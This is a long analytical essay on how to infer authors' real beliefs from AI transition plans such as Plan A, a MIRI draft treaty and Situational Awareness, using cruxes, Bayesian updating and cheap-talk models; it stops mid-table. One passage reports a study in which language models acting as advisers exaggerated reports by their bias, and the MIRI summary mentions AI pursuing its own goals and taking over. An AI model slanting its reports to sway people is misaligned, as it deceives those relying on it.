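# How to read AI transition plans as persuasion, and what they show about their authors' beliefs

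## What transition plans are, and why they may not report what their authors believe

A transition plan is a published account of how the world, a government or a company should get through the arrival of AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Some plans are essays of a few thousand words, and others are draft treaties or year-by-year scenarios with technical supplements. Nearly all combine a forecast of what AI will soon be able to do with recommendations for how somebody, usually a government, should respond.

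These plans come from heads of AI companies, former employees of those companies, research institutes and campaign groups. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the US government to require outside testing of the strongest models and to have the power to block their release, much as it does with airplanes. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and put off superintelligence (AI far better than people at everything) until 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has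 long warned of extinction from AI, presents a draft treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, assumes that AI could cause extinction and works out what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years.

### Why analysts look for cruxes

Plans that start from similar fears can reach very different conclusions, and people who compare them usually look for cruxes to explain why. In *Double-Crux*, Ruby gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One believes there are crocodiles in it, the other believes there are none, and either would switch sides if persuaded about the crocodiles, so the crux is whether there are crocodiles. The water may also be cold, but if the temperature wouldn't change either person's mind, it is not a crux, however long they talk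 about it.

A crux of a transition plan is a belief the author couldn't give up without changing the recommendation. Cruxes come in degrees. In a short definition for the AI Alignment Forum, Bensinger, Arnold and gjm require only that losing the belief should change one's mind "a lot", so a belief can be a crux even if the recommendation doesn't depend on it entirely.

In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh sorts plans into five types and lists the conditions under which each would work. "Dominance", in which one country gets far ahead and stays there, needs either a large lead or AI that is easy to control. Here he has in mind *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. "Relinquishment", a moratorium, makes more sense if control is very hard and nobody can easily build powerful AI in secret. "Immunization",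 which means hardening society against attacks, needs defenses to improve faster than attacks do. Listing these conditions turns a disagreement between plans into a few questions about the world, some of which research could answer. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* reduces three major strategies further, to two variables: how soon very powerful AI will arrive, and how hard alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is.

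Plan A and the MIRI treaty both rest on a deal between Washington and Beijing and on tracking down the world's AI chips. But Plan A aims for AI at the level of top human geniuses by the mid-2030s and would use it to solve alignment, while the MIRI treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would stop before AI can automate AI research. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives three reasons for not waiting longer: arms control deals tend to fall apart; China might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips and could reach a dangerous system with them in somewhat more than a decade; and better chips and algorithms would eventually put such systems within reach of a university lab. Scher and colleagues share the worry about better algorithms but would restrict the research. They add that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should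 prepare for a long wait. In the comments under AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader who preferred a longer halt told one of Plan A's authors that the root of their disagreement was probably how hard alignment is.

That may well be right. But the whole exercise assumes that the reasons on the page are the reasons in the authors' heads.

### Report and advocacy

A transition plan can be read as a report of belief or as advocacy. In a report, the author writes down what they think, such as what AI will do and whether a treaty would help, so each sentence is fairly direct evidence of what they believe. If the plan is advocacy, the author is trying to get a particular reader to do something. Each sentence is then evidence of what the author expects that reader to respond to, and only indirect evidence of anything else.

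In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) reads two 2024 essays as advocacy, one by Amodei and one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He finds the same four moves in both. Each author says he is not a prophet but prophesies anyway, presents advanced AI as the next step in history, concedes some risks within an optimistic frame, and casts his own firm as indispensable without naming it as a business. Barkett also considers a blunter reading, that talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and humanitarian talk keeps regulators friendly, and calls it incomplete but not wrong.

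It is hard to infer beliefs from this sort of analysis because a sincere author and a cynical one could both make all four moves. Someone who believes that AI will cure most diseases, and that their own company is the safest one to build it, would write much the same essay as a cynic would. Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs "better marketing" and calls it his duty to be open about the risks. Because he says this in a persuasive essay, it can't settle whether he is sincere, but it is no reason to disbelieve him.

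Often one text is both, and Plan A is an unusually well documented case because Alexander, speaking only for himself, described some of the editing. The team moved the part about the far future to an epilogue and a supplement, fearing that a discussion of which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off Washington policymakers. Alexander writes of a "citizen's dividend" after somebody warned him not to use "UBI" (universal basic income). He and the team left his name off the list of authors, partly so that he could discuss the plan freely with less bad press.

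None of this suggests that the team doubts its own recommendations. It wrote a supplement on space governance, which people don't usually do just for show. The wish to persuade affected how the material was arranged and named, but as far as anyone can tell, the content is what the authors think. Even so, an analyst has to ask which belief a passage expresses. AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so a reader who took 2040 as the authors' forecast for superintelligence would have misread a candid document. In the scenario, superintelligence would have come in 2030 if the two governments had not stepped in.

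### Five things an author may do

Tailoring means choosing what to say, stress, rename or leave out to suit particular readers, and it need not involve any false statement. For example, a researcher might think that humans will probably lose control of AI within a few years, and she might want all work on stronger models to stop. When writing for a legislature's defense committee, she might do any of the following.

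- Select true points: she thinks AI could help terrorists and could also escape control, and she writes only about the terrorists.
- Change the emphasis: she covers both, with ten pages on terrorists and a footnote on loss of control.
- Rename the problem: she writes "reliability of autonomous systems" where she would normally write "loss of control".
- Ask for a second-best proposal: she wants a halt and asks for a licensing scheme, because the committee might actually pass one.
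- State what she thinks false: she assures the committee that licensing would make the strongest models safe, and she doesn't believe it.

Only the false assurance is a lie in the ordinary sense. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) requires a statement that the speaker believes is false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. An omission is not a lie under this definition because it is not a statement, and an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not a lie because the speaker believed it. The definition also excludes a true statement that the speaker hopes will mislead, which philosophers call a palter. In the entry's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary went on a date with Valentino last night, but she answers only that he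 has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true.

So an author can avoid lying and still leave readers with a false picture. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, compare two ways of presenting the same data on breast cancer screening. One is to say that screening cuts the risk of dying from the disease by 25 percent, and the other is to say that it prevents one death among 1,000 women. Both are true, but the first sounds much more impressive. They also discuss a case closer to a false statement. By their account, Anthony Fauci, the US president's chief medical adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic, suggested that herd immunity would require vaccinating 60 to 70 percent of people, and later said that this had not exactly reflected the truth as he understood it.

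The difference between a second-best proposal and a lie can be small, and it depends on what the author says about the proposal. Asking for licensing while wanting a halt is ordinary politics. Amodei, for example, has written that the milder measures Anthropic used to ask for "felt like all that was possible". But it would be a lie to tell a committee that licensing is enough while believing that it isn't.

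Some people reject this distinction. The encyclopedia entry describes philosophers who count any intentionally deceptive message as a lie, and others who would include withholding information. In AI policy, Leahy and Gabe took a similar view in 2023, during a dispute over responsible scaling policies, which are companies' promises to add safeguards as their models grow stronger. They had met many people who privately thought that progress toward human-level AI should stop but publicly backed something milder, taking care never to say anything untrue. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, whatever the intention. The first commenter under their post objected that people don't use the word that way, and added that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere.

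The reply is right about the word, but Leahy and Gabe also reported an effect that doesn't depend on it. People kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a halt. If Leahy and Gabe were right about what the community thought in private, those people had wrongly inferred beliefs from proposals. Nate Soares of MIRI made a related complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* in 2025. He had advised friends drafting SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor later vetoed, to be much more explicit about extinction. The bill ended up more or less asking companies for annual safety reports, and Soares thinks politicians took it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. Both complaints come from advocates of blunt speech, who have a stake in finding timidity around them, so they are weak evidence of how common tailoring is, though better evidence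 that it happens.

### When every stated premise becomes a crux

A stated premise is a reason an author gives for a recommendation, whether or not it is the author's own reason. Copying stated premises into a table and labeling them cruxes is a mistake.

Scher and colleagues are open about which reasons for a halt are their own. They write that the case for it rests primarily on misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals of their own and take over. They add that a halt would also help with unemployment, misuse and war, so people who are not worried about misalignment might support it too. An analyst who listed unemployment among MIRI's cruxes would be mistaken, because nothing in the paper suggests that good news about jobs would soften the institute's position.

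Scher and colleagues argue several times that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act, but 10 percent is not the institute's own estimate. The paper opens with the thesis of a book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to extinction. The 10 percent figure is for readers who find that thesis too strong. If a new survey of experts put the chance at 5 percent, the argument for those readers would weaken, but the authors' own view probably wouldn't change. Their case for a pause of some years may also depend less on misalignment than it seems to, since they contend that governments would need years to deal with the other problems even if somebody solved alignment quickly.

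Misreading a less forthcoming author does more damage. Suppose an analyst reads the paper the researcher wrote for the defense committee and records "terrorist access to AI" as her crux. When a good defense against AI-assisted terrorism appears, the analyst predicts that she will drop her licensing scheme, but she doesn't. Her critics spend a year refuting the terrorism argument and are puzzled that she hasn't changed her mind. A colleague who shares her real fear has written about job losses for a trade union, so in the analyst's table they seem to disagree about what matters. Two authors who wrote for the defense committee would seem to agree even if they had opposite views of the danger.

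An analyst can just as easily make the opposite mistake of treating every stated premise as a tactic and assuming that the authors believe whatever the analyst already suspected. One commenter on Leahy and Gabe's post suggested that many people may not have called for a halt simply because they don't believe in one, and worried that the post would turn real disagreement into accusations of secret dishonesty. Some authors also deliberately avoid tailoring their arguments to their audience. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects "safe-seeming messaging" as a basis for policy.

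Omissions from a plan are also hard to interpret. One of Plan A's authors, asked in the comments why a variant of the plan left out human intelligence enhancement, said that he had gone into less detail on the variants in general, that he thought enhancement less important than others did, and that he had been "a bit reticent" about a topic that would "raise a lot of hackles". Readers could not have told from the omission alone how much of it was due to tact.

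A stated premise is therefore a candidate for a crux, a belief on which the author's recommendations depend, and the analyst has to test it. The analyst first calculates how much a sentence meant to persuade should shift an estimate of what its author believes. Next, the analyst identifies the plan's intended readers and what the author wants them to do, compares the plan with what the same author has told other readers, and looks for omissions and for requests included only because they seemed achievable. The analyst then turns to evidence outside the published texts, starting with any private records that have become public and moving on to what the author has done or given up. Finally, the analyst enters the results in a crux map, a table of each author's cruxes, and judges how much of it the evidence supports.

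## How much a persuasive text can reveal: the logic and the arithmetic

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the head of an AI company really believes that AI will be able to do most office work within three years. Before reading her work, the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that she does. Then she publishes a plan that makes this claim. How much the analyst should change the 50% estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would write the claim if she believed it, divided by the probability that she would write it if she didn't.

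### Updating by likelihood ratio

The calculation is easiest in odds. A 50 percent chance that the author believes a claim is odds of 1 to 1. If the plan is a plain report of belief, the probability that it makes the claim might be 0.9 if the author believes it and 0.1 if not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 makes them 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance.

Suppose she wrote the same sentence for investors, who like to hear that AI will soon do much of the paid work. An executive who doubted the claim might well make it anyway, say with probability 0.7. The ratio drops to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the analyst's confidence that she believes the claim should rise only from 50 to 56 percent.

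The table adds three more cases, each starting again from 50 percent. All the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real author.

| What the analyst finds | Probability if she holds the belief | Probability if she doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, in a report of belief | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| The claim, in a text that would make it almost regardless | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% |
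| The claim, in a text with an even chance of being either kind | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 69% |
| An admission that hurts her case | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% |
| No mention of the subject | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 40% |

When the analyst can't tell which kind of text it is, they use 0.4, the average of 0.1 and 0.7. The result, 69 percent, is a little below the midpoint between 56 and 90 because the claim is also evidence about the kind of text. Advocates make the claim more often than reporters do, so after reading it the analyst should raise the probability that the text is advocacy from 50 to about 62 percent.

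For the admission, suppose she is arguing against a tax on AI and concedes that most office workers will need public support within three years. Supporters of the tax will quote that for months. Only three in ten executives who held the belief would say so, but only about two in a hundred of the others would, and the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of those two figures. The second figure is the less secure one. Some authors concede things because frankness wins trust for the rest of the argument, and if one in ten of the executives who doubted the claim would do that, the probability that she believes it falls from 94 to 75 percent. Mild concessions like those Barkett noted seem to be common in the genre, so the high ratio applies only to admissions that an opponent could use.

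The omission lowers the estimate only to 40 percent, because many executives who held the belief would avoid such a frightening subject. The same omission would be much stronger evidence in a plan devoted entirely to employment. If only one in ten believers would leave the claim out of such a plan, compared with nine in ten doubters, the estimate falls to 10 percent.

An analyst can multiply the ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent of one another, given what the author believes. Ten investor letters with a ratio of 1.3 each would raise the estimate above 90 percent if the author had decided separately what to say in each one. If her staff pasted one approved sentence into all ten, they count as one letter. Analysts can easily miss this, because a long list of quotations looks like a lot of evidence.

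The result also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. An analyst who began at 20 percent would reach 69 percent after a report of belief, but only 24 percent after the investor text. Persuasive texts change estimates very little, which may be why two analysts who disagree can read the same essay and each think it confirms their view.

### Filtered evidence

Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) explains why advocacy is such weak evidence. In its example, one of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and the owners bid for the services of a clever arguer. The owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the foot of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with true signs in its favor, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The arguer leaves out every sign that favors box A. Because the auction settled the conclusion before the arguer listed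 any signs, the conclusion is evidence of who paid more, and perhaps of nothing else. If a curious person instead lists all the signs first and then estimates an 85 percent chance that box B contains the diamond, the estimate is evidence about the box, because different signs would have led to a different number.

But the blue stamp is there, and a reader can't just forget it. Yudkowsky took up this problem the next day in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, using a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

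Three speakers show how wide the range is:

- One picked those three flips before seeing any results. The probability that the coin favors heads is 89 percent.
- Another always reports every head, so the other seven flips were tails. The probability is 6 percent.
- A third wants people to think the coin favors heads, and names three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three. The probability is 59 percent, because even a coin that favors tails produces three or more heads in ten flips about 70 percent of the time.

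The third speaker is in much the same position as the executive writing to investors. Everything the speaker says is true, but it should hardly change what listeners believe.

Unlike Yudkowsky, the analyst is asking about the arguer rather than the box or the coin. Even an excellent argument can reveal very little about the person making it. A well-documented fact about chip smuggling is evidence about smuggling, whoever cites it, but it is poor evidence that smuggling is why the author wants export controls, because an author with some other motive would cite it too.

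A persuasive text is also informative when its case is weaker than expected. In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky noted that a listener's confidence in box B should rise with every point the arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener learns that there are no more points. Another commenter, "g", suggested comparing the case the advocate makes with the case a skilled advocate could make if the evidence were evenly balanced. Suppose an institute with a large staff spends ninety pages on how to verify a treaty and one thin paragraph on why China would sign it. The authors probably looked for a better argument and didn't find one, and they may know that this part is weak.

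There are two objections to the story of the boxes. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that it is hard to argue convincingly for something false, so a convincing case is still some evidence. *Against the Bottom Line* argues that how the writer chose the conclusion matters, not whether it came before the argument.

This second objection matters a great deal for transition plans, because nearly everyone who writes one knows what it will recommend before starting. Someone might spend five years becoming convinced that AI development must stop and then write a completely one-sided pamphlet about it. The pamphlet would still recommend what its author believes, because the author reached that conclusion by thinking about the question before writing. So although one-sidedness shows that a text is advocacy, it doesn't show that the advocate is insincere.

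Yudkowsky meant the story mainly as a warning about one's own reasoning, and he cautions readers against using it to dismiss whatever they dislike. He writes that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

Even a reader who knows all about the filter can be swayed by it. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with a model they called Bayesian persuasion. A prosecutor decides what investigation to run and must report the result honestly. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. So the prosecutor picks a test that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is just enough to convict, so the judge reasons correctly and still convicts 60 percent of all defendants, knowing that only 30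 percent are guilty. Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most real cases, as the model requires, so the percentages don't carry over to policy papers, though chosen evidence can still move a careful reader of them.

### Cheap talk with one audience

The prosecutor couldn't lie about the test, but much of a transition plan has no such safeguard. When an author writes that a danger is grave, nobody can check whether the author believes it, and the author gives up nothing by writing it, whereas resigning over the danger would mean giving up a job. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information cheap talk can carry when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

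In the simplest version, the danger from AI is a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the author knows x. A legislature must choose how strict to make a law, on the same scale, and wants the strictness to equal x. The author wants it to equal x + b, where b is the author's bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the law's strictness and the strictness that side wants. Both prefer stricter laws when the danger is greater, so their interests partly coincide.

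Even a small bias makes exact reports unsustainable. Suppose b = 1/20, or 0.05. If the legislature accepted numbers at face value, an author who knew the danger was 0.50 would announce 0.55. Once the legislature learned to subtract 0.05, the author would announce 0.60, and this would continue until the numbers conveyed no information.

Vaguer statements can survive. Suppose the author says only which of several ranges x falls in, and the legislature sets the law at the midpoint of that range. An author whose x lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise authors just beside the border would switch to the other one. With squared losses, being indifferent means that x + b lies halfway between the two midpoints. Writing t₀, t₁, t₂ for three neighboring borders, the condition at t₁ is

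t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂)/4,

and rearranging it gives (t₂ − t₁) = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b. Each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges, their lengths must add up to 1, so the first has length 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. This has to be greater than zero, so the number of messages the legislature can tell apart is the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three can work. The intervals have lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, so the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. The author can credibly say that the danger is low (below about 0.13), medium (up to about 0.47) or high (above that), and the legislature sets the law at 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15 respectively. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the thresholds for other biases. Four messages are possible only if the bias is below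 1/24, three if it is below 1/12, and two if it is below 1/4. Above 1/4, messages convey nothing, and the legislature sets the law at 1/2 whatever the author writes.

This author wants strict laws, so "low" places the danger in the bottom 13 percent of the scale, while "high" covers more than half of it. When somebody who favors strict rules says that a particular danger is small, the statement is therefore precise as well as believable, whereas the same person's alarm is vague. The reverse is true for an author who wants lax rules. The admission in the table had a high ratio for a similar reason.

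Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, adds two points about cheap talk in general. One is that it carries no information if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A job applicant always wants the higher wage, so an employer learns nothing from the applicant's own word for their ability. An executive who only ever wants a higher share price is in the same position. The other is that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody listens and the speaker, knowing this, says nothing meaningful, even if the two sides want exactly the same thing. The bias therefore sets a ceiling on what the talk can convey and doesn't guarantee that it conveys anything. (The general theorem holds for many other payoffs and distributions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their corrigendum, repaired errors in its proof and left the result unchanged.)

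*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in laboratory versions of this game often reveal more than the theory allows. The researchers also put eight language models in the author's position and collected nearly 40,000 messages. At a bias of 0.12, where the theory allows two distinct messages, the models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. A reader who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. If an author always exaggerates by about the same amount, a reader who knows that amount can correct for it in the same way.

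### Cheap talk with two audiences

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the author addresses one legislature, whereas a published plan also reaches investors, employees and rivals. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) asks when a public statement is more credible than a private one. In its model, the speaker knows which of two states of the world is true, and each audience chooses between two actions based on its beliefs. The speaker's total gain or loss from speaking publicly is the sum of the gains or losses from each audience.

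Imagine a company that knows whether its next model is strong or weak. Investors pay more for a strong model, and regulators treat it more harshly. Some invented stakes, all measured against misleading the audience in question:

| If the company tells the truth | To investors alone | To regulators alone | To both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is strong | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| The model is weak | −1 | +3 | +2 |

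In private, the company would tell investors that a weak model is strong and tell regulators that a strong model is weak, so neither audience can believe what it says. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. Telling the truth is then its best choice whether the model is strong or weak, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their examples are a firm facing bond raters and a union, and a politician facing liberals and conservatives.

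Different stakes can reverse the result. Suppose the company gains 1 from being honest with its regulators in either state, but gains 5 if investors learn that the model is strong and loses 5 if they learn that it is weak. In private, it would tell the regulators the truth. In public, admitting to a weak model would leave it 4 worse off overall, so it would call any model strong, and its claim would be uninformative. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and give the example of letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the writer knows that the candidate will read them. In an intermediate case, one-sided discipline, the speaker would be honest in private with only one audience, and that audience's presence keeps the speaker honest with the other.

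An analyst can't rank public statements above private ones, or the reverse, without knowing what each audience would reward. Private listeners have preferences too, so what an author tells them isn't necessarily the author's real view. A claim made in front of investors and regulators together deserves extra weight if the two would reward opposite lies. If both audiences like the same lie, as investors and defense officials might when a company says that its models are extremely powerful, neither discourages it, and adding the second audience only increases the incentive to exaggerate.

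Farrell and Gibbons proved that a speaker with reason to be honest to each audience in private also has reason to be honest in public. The proof depends on having only two possible states of the world. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three and found cases in which the speaker can credibly convey information in private but not in public. In a laboratory experiment, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes how the speaker and the first audience communicate.

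Sometimes the best policy toward two audiences is to tell neither anything. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay as long as they have a fair chance of getting it, but the loser will leave on finding out. The boss's best way to keep both is to reveal nothing about the decision. Similarly, an author who needs support from both people who want a permanent ban on superintelligence and people who want a short pause may well be vague about how long the pause should last.

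### When silence is telling

Vagueness and omission are safer for authors when readers can't check the facts, because readers who can check may infer everything the author left out. Grossman and Milgrom each studied the case where readers can check in 1981, using models in which speakers can withhold facts but can't lie about them. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds about a product is unfavorable.

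Suppose several AI companies have each run the same safety test, with scores from 1 to 10, all equally likely. Each company can publish a certified result or stay silent. If readers assume that silent companies are average, they will guess 5.5, so companies with a 6 or higher gain by publishing. That leaves scores from 1 to 5, which average 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 publish too. The remaining scores average 2, so companies with a 3 publish. Readers then lower their guess to 1.5, and companies with a 2 publish. Economists call this process unraveling. It ends with only the companies that scored 1 staying silent, so readers can infer their score.

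The argument needs several conditions, and transition plans often lack at least one of them.

Unraveling is complete only if readers know that the author has the information. Suppose that half of the companies never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. Unraveling then stops partway. Readers guess that a silent company's score is about 4.6, so companies with 5 or better publish. Those with scores from 1 to 4 stay silent, and readers can't tell them from the companies that have nothing to report. Similarly, an author who says nothing about China's hidden chips may have no estimate of them.

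Full disclosure also depends on the speaker and listener ranking the possibilities in the same order, from worst news to best, as Sobel notes. A finding that a model can discover new software vulnerabilities might please a defense ministry and alarm a civil liberties group, so readers can't infer from silence whether the model has that ability.

Disclosure must also have few drawbacks. Authors have page limits, trade secrets and sometimes security clearances. If the drawbacks of publishing outweigh the benefit of a slightly better reputation, middling companies stay silent along with the bad ones.

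Above all, readers have to be able to verify the fact. They can verify a test score, or a company's spending on lobbying where the law requires disclosure, but not a belief, because nobody can prove that they really expect superintelligence by 2030. If a company's plan leaves out a test result that the company is known to have, the unraveling argument applies nearly in full, and readers can assume that the result was bad. If the plan leaves out its author's view on whether humans will keep control, readers can only make the weak inference in the table, from 50 percent to 40.

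### Which assumptions published plans break

All of these models leave out factors that matter in writing about AI policy. Some of these factors make a plan more informative than the theory implies, and others make it less informative.

People usually have reasons not to lie. An author who gets caught loses standing with colleagues, many people dislike lying even when it's safe, and a company selling shares is legally liable for misleading statements in its prospectus. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places real speakers between the two standard models, one in which speakers can say anything they like and one in which they must tell the truth. Farrell and Gibbons explicitly set reputation aside. People who write transition plans tend to publish for years, and their critics keep old copies, so their flat assertions deserve somewhat more trust than pure cheap talk. Omissions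 and changes of emphasis deserve much less of this extra trust, because they rarely damage anyone's reputation.

Because plans cover many subjects, readers can also learn from how an author compares them. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a speaker who can't credibly say how large either of two quantities is may still be believed about which is larger. An author therefore reveals more by ranking dangers, or by saying which of two measures to keep if lawmakers will pass only one, than by calling every danger grave. The result requires that the speaker have no special reason to push one item over the other, and an author writing about terrorism for a defense committee has such a reason.

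In the models, the speaker knows the truth, but people who write transition plans are guessing about the future, and their incentives may have shaped their guesses before they started writing. An executive whose fortune depends on rapid progress may sincerely come to expect it. Her claim is then weak evidence about AI but good evidence of what she believes, which is what the analyst wants to know. Beliefs are harder to infer from a plan with six authors, because a sentence that all six accepted may not be exactly what any of them thinks.

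The theorists also assume that, in equilibrium, readers know how the speaker chooses messages and interpret each one correctly. Actual readers don't have this understanding. If Soares is right about SB 1047, politicians took the bill at face value, whereas a rational listener would have allowed for understatement. So an analyst shouldn't infer that a message is honest just because readers believed it.

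The most troublesome assumption is that everybody knows the speaker's bias, as Crawford and Sobel's legislature knows b exactly. The analyst usually has to estimate both the bias and the belief, partly from the same document. This can easily lead to circular reasoning, where the analyst assumes the author is slanting the text because she doesn't believe it, then treats the slant as evidence of her disbelief. In the table, uncertainty about the bias affects the 0.7, the chance that an executive who doubted the claim would have made it anyway. If that chance were 0.5, the investor text would raise the estimate to 64 percent; if it were 0.85, to only 51 percent. An analyst who can't tell which value is closer to the truth should report the range of estimates.

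## Identify the intended readers and what they are asked to do

An executive's claim that AI will soon do most office work is weak evidence of her beliefs if she makes it to investors, and much stronger evidence if she makes it to lawmakers considering a tax on AI. So before weighing a claim, the analyst has to find out who the author was writing for and what the author wanted them to do.

### Start from the request

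Four questions usually settle this.

1. Whom does the author address? Some authors name their readers, but it is safer to find the request and ask who could grant it.
2. What can these readers do that other people can't? A legislature can pass a law, an intelligence agency can vet staff, and an engineer can refuse to work for a company.
3. What do they already fear or want? The analyst should answer this from sources other than the plan, because otherwise it is tempting to assume that the readers have whatever fears the author mentions.
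4. Which passages would be pointless for anyone else? Nearly every reader can use a forecast, but a paragraph on security clearances is there for people who grant them or would have to get them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, Amodei asks for wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and mandatory outside testing of the strongest models. Only lawmakers can enact these, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing alongside the essay. Many lawmakers worry about stifling a new industry, and Amodei concedes early on that regulators often lack the information they need. He also wants any power to block a model to come with protections against political favoritism, which would matter far more to a lawmaker whose party might lose the next election than to an engineer.

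### Six clues

When the request is vague, or seems to be meant for several groups at once, other features of the text can help.

- Vocabulary: authors leave a term unexplained when they expect readers to know it, and explain it when they don't.
- Historical analogies: these tend to bring a remedy with them. Amodei compares AI to airplanes and drugs, which government agencies test before sale. An author who compares it to the atomic bomb is preparing readers for secrecy and a government project. (Amodei expects that the strongest systems may one day resemble nuclear materials, and says that stricter measures might then be needed.)
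- Place of publication: a personal website is open to everyone, so it says little, but early access can say more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei shared a 38-page essay with the outlet before publishing it. The essay was *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the dangers of AI, and he evidently wanted it to reach people who don't read his website.
- People thanked for comments: they show whose objections the author heard while writing. They may be friends of the author rather than the people the author hopes to move.
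- Separate versions: if an author publishes a short version for the public and a long one for specialists, the analyst can compare them line by line.
- The closing request: authors often end by telling readers what to do or how to feel about it, and at that point they usually have particular people in mind.

Vocabulary is probably the least reliable of the six, because people pick up the language of whoever they spend time with. The request and the passages that only one group could use are better evidence.

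### *Situational Awareness* as a text for security officials

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the series is 165 pages long, and he launched an AI investment fund alongside it. He forecasts AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the work of a skilled professional) by about 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

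Leopold Aschenbrenner makes his main request in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a joint venture with AI labs and cloud companies, much as the Defense Department works with Boeing. The core researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars. Only the federal government could do this, so the intended readers are probably the people who run or fund its security agencies.

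The vocabulary fits readers who work in national security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner wants AI secrets protected as carefully as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber, and wants the National Security Agency or something similar to keep attacking the labs' defenses to find the holes. He predicts that letting AI breakthroughs leak to China will be "the national security establishment's single greatest regret" of the decade, a warning that would have little effect on most other readers.

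Aschenbrenner's analogies also fit his intended readers. He repeatedly refers to the Manhattan Project and to Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged his colleagues to keep nuclear research secret. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a technological lead of 20 or 30 years can be. The US-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI would squeeze decades of military research into that time.

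The table lists five of his claims, with what a security official could do with each and who else might find it useful.

| Claim | Use to a security official | Other readers who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| US labs will leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months | Justifies vetting, clearances and secure buildings | Lab managers, who could fix the simpler problems themselves |
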